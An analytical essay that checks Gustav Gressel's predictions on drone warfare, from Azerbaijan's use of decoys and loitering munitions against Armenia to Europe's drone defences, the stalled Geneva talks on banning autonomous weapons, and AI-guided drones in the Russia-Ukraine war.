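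Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes into unmanned decoys, which led Armenian crews to switch on their radars and reveal their positions. It also reportedly used KORAL, a Turkish jamming system, against the radars. Whelan thinks this made the difference, because the main Turkish drone, the Bayraktar TB2, has a wider wingspan than an F-16, and systems like Armenia's had already shot down many TB2s in Libya. If that is right, Gressel's point about filters can't be the whole explanation. Hecht agrees with Gressel that the older long-range systems could not detect the drones, and adds that the TB2 could fire from beyond the reach of most short-range ones. The Tor was the one type that threatened the TB2, and Armenia apparently had only six Tor launchers.

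Gressel was also too categorical about jammers. Armenia had a Russian Repellent-1, which Pashinyan said did not work, and later used a Polye-21, which affected the drones but operated only briefly. Gressel counted eight Su-30s, while Whelan counts four. Pashinyan admitted in 2021 that Armenia had bought them without missiles, which is a simpler explanation than Russian diplomacy for why they stayed on the ground.

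Gressel's argument is weakest where it applies Armenia's experience to Europe. He argues that Armenia lost control of the air because its ally did not intervene and it kept its own fighters out of the war. Most EU countries belong to NATO and could expect allied fighters to help defend them, so by his own reasoning they would not start from Armenia's position. Hecht thinks advanced air forces have very little to learn from this war, though ground and air-defence forces have a lot.

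But fighters are an expensive way to shoot down cheap drones, and they can't be everywhere. When around 20 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO sent F-35s and shot down only a few of them. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor* (2026) shows what a prepared defence can do. In April 2026 Russia launched a record 6,583 long-range drones at civilian targets in Ukraine. Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of them, but 722 got through. Gressel was right that Europe lacked this kind of defence, although "as miserably" was an overstatement.

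### The forecast about autonomous weapons

Azerbaijan also used the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. An operator can search for targets through its camera. Its predecessor, the Harpy, homed in on radar transmissions without an operator. Gressel wrote that the Harop, unlike other drones, did not need a guidance link and so could keep working in adverse conditions, though less effectively.

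Gressel expected armies to conclude that weapons that find their own targets are more valuable when the enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot. He wrote that the experience would "certainly" prompt more research into AI and autonomous weapons in the United States, China, Russia, Turkey, Israel and South Africa. He expected these countries to work out how to combine such weapons with their ground forces, and to reject the treaty ban that Europeans had in mind.

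This is a forecast, and Gressel did not say he welcomed it. He thought autonomous weapons would make armies faster and more effective, but he did not discuss whether using them would be lawful or right. He described the countries on his list as armies "likely to prepare to fight wars in the future", which sounds a little impatient with Europe but does not amount to an argument against a ban.

The case for a ban on autonomous weapons starts with the people they might kill. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, calls for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, and on any whose effects humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender as well as civilians, but software that has learned to recognise a soldier may not recognise that the soldier is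 surrendering.

A German text from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation raises the problem of responsibility for mistakes made by autonomous weapons. If a drone mistakes a family for a gun crew, neither the commander nor the programmer chose that target, and no court can punish a drone. The text still supports autonomy under rules, and notes that the German armed forces already use it in the Patriot air-defence system. Patriot targets aircraft and missiles, which are easier to tell from civilians than a man with a rifle is, but Patriot batteries still shot down two allied jets in Iraq in 2003.

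A ban would also be hard to enforce. The same drone can attack with or without a human's approval, depending on its software, and inspectors could not tell which by looking at it. A government that suspects its enemy of cheating has a reason to cheat too, especially if jamming would otherwise ground its drones. Supporters of a treaty can reply that rules may still restrain exports and give prosecutors a basis for bringing cases, even if some armies break them.

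Gressel's forecast about the treaty has held up so far. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva considered whether to start negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, all three of which were on Gressel's list. Austria, his own country, was one of seven leading the push for a treaty. But the conference works by consensus among 128 countries, and an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which cites the *Guardian*. The countries agreed only to work on a text that may carry no legal obligations. They will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

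In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Stepanenko (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as racing to develop AI drones, partly to get around jamming, the motive Gressel had foreseen. Neither side was yet using them on a large scale. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, told Nover, for *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that there were no "killer robots" at the front yet. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in July 2025 that full autonomy would probably take years (NV, 2025).

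However, a presidential adviser said in Ukrinform's *Ukraine deploys AI in frontline unmanned systems* (2025) that Ukraine had begun using autonomous guidance in some attack drones. In its common form, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. This solves the broken-link problem Gressel described, but the drone isn't a fully autonomous weapon because a human still decides what to attack.

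Russia seems to have gone further in 2026. In September Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelensky on technology, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-powered drones. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports that Russian troops attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May with one such drone, the V2U. Beskrestnov expects long-range Shahed drones to "also" start using AI to identify targets, which implies that some Russian drones already do. He has some reason to stress Russia's lead, since he wants Ukraine to catch up, but he is an electronic-warfare specialist and named the drones.

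Gressel was right about the motive, the research and the treaty. This was a fairly safe forecast, since Israel had been selling the Harpy for decades and the big military powers had never shown much interest in a ban. His more ambitious prediction, that autonomous weapons would speed up ground manoeuvres, has not come true in Ukraine, where the front moves slowly. He also didn't foresee a cheaper answer to jamming. Both sides now fly drones that a human pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. Gressel does not seem to have published anything on risks from AI outside warfare.

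### What drones can and cannot do

Gressel discussed Europe's defences again in *Lessons for Europe* (2025), an ECFR podcast recorded on 24 September with Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Dignitas Fund. The hosts asked what a layered and affordable defence against drones would look like, how quickly Ukraine could train NATO countries, and how Europe and Ukraine could pay to become less dependent on Chinese components. ECFR's written summary includes these questions but not his answers.

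Cost is the main difficulty with such a defence, because a defender who fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will run out of missiles or money. To avoid this, Ukraine also uses interceptor drones, but these fly only a little faster than their targets. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 kilometres an hour and starts 4 kilometres behind a drone flying at 180. It needs two minutes to catch up, during which the target covers another 6 kilometres. A missile flying at 3,000 kilometres an hour needs about five seconds. The interceptor's crew therefore has to know the target's path in advance, and Kyiv Dialogue warns that even small errors can lead to a miss. Good radar coverage and plot fusion matter even more for cheap interceptors than for expensive missiles.

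In the spring of 2026 Gressel was fairly optimistic about Ukraine's drones. According to Kyiv Dialogue, he said that Fedorov, by then defence minister, had introduced a system that uses AI to analyse combat operations, and that strikes on Russian troops 30 to 100 kilometres away had since become much more successful. The timing fits, but Fedorov also changed procurement and personnel policy, so it is hard to say how much the AI contributed. Colonel Reisner also gave AI much of the credit in Niemeyer's *Mit KI erleben wir einen Evolutionsschritt im Krieg* (2026). A speaker in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributed Ukraine's improvement more to better cooperation between drones, infantry and artillery.

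Gressel also warned against overrating Ukraine's technological lead, because the Russian army had so far adapted to every challenge. He said Russia had become better at reconnaissance. In his view, Ukraine had to disrupt missile and drone production inside Russia during 2026, or it would face heavy attacks on its power supply the following winter with fewer interceptors than before.

He did not want to rely on drones for those strikes. He told Ukrinform that ballistic missiles had the best chance of getting through Russian air defences, and that Europe should help Ukraine mass-produce them. Ukraine has also found ballistic missiles harder to intercept, stopping only 17 per cent of Russia's in April 2026, compared with 89 per cent of its drones and cruise missiles. A shortage of Patriot interceptors probably explains part of the gap, and Russia's defences may perform differently.

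Frank Sauer, who studies military technology at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, is blunter about the limits of drones. He says in *Warum Drohnen für einen Sieg der Ukraine nicht reichen* (Quint, 2026) that single soldiers with small drones can now hit targets that once required whole artillery battalions, but that nobody can take and hold ground with drones. He thinks drones have a lasting effect only as part of a system with reconnaissance, electronic warfare, air defence, artillery and longer-range weapons.

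Gressel's account of Nagorno-Karabakh fits this well, since drones found the Armenians, artillery and missiles cut them off, and soldiers took the positions. Sauer's rule is truer of attack than of defence, because drones can make ground too dangerous for the other side to cross, which is a large part of holding it. Small drones also carry small warheads. Hecht wrote in 2022 that an army needing a bigger bomb still had to send a manned aircraft. In April 2026 Russia dropped around 7,000 glide bombs on Ukraine, slightly more than the number of long-range drones it launched.
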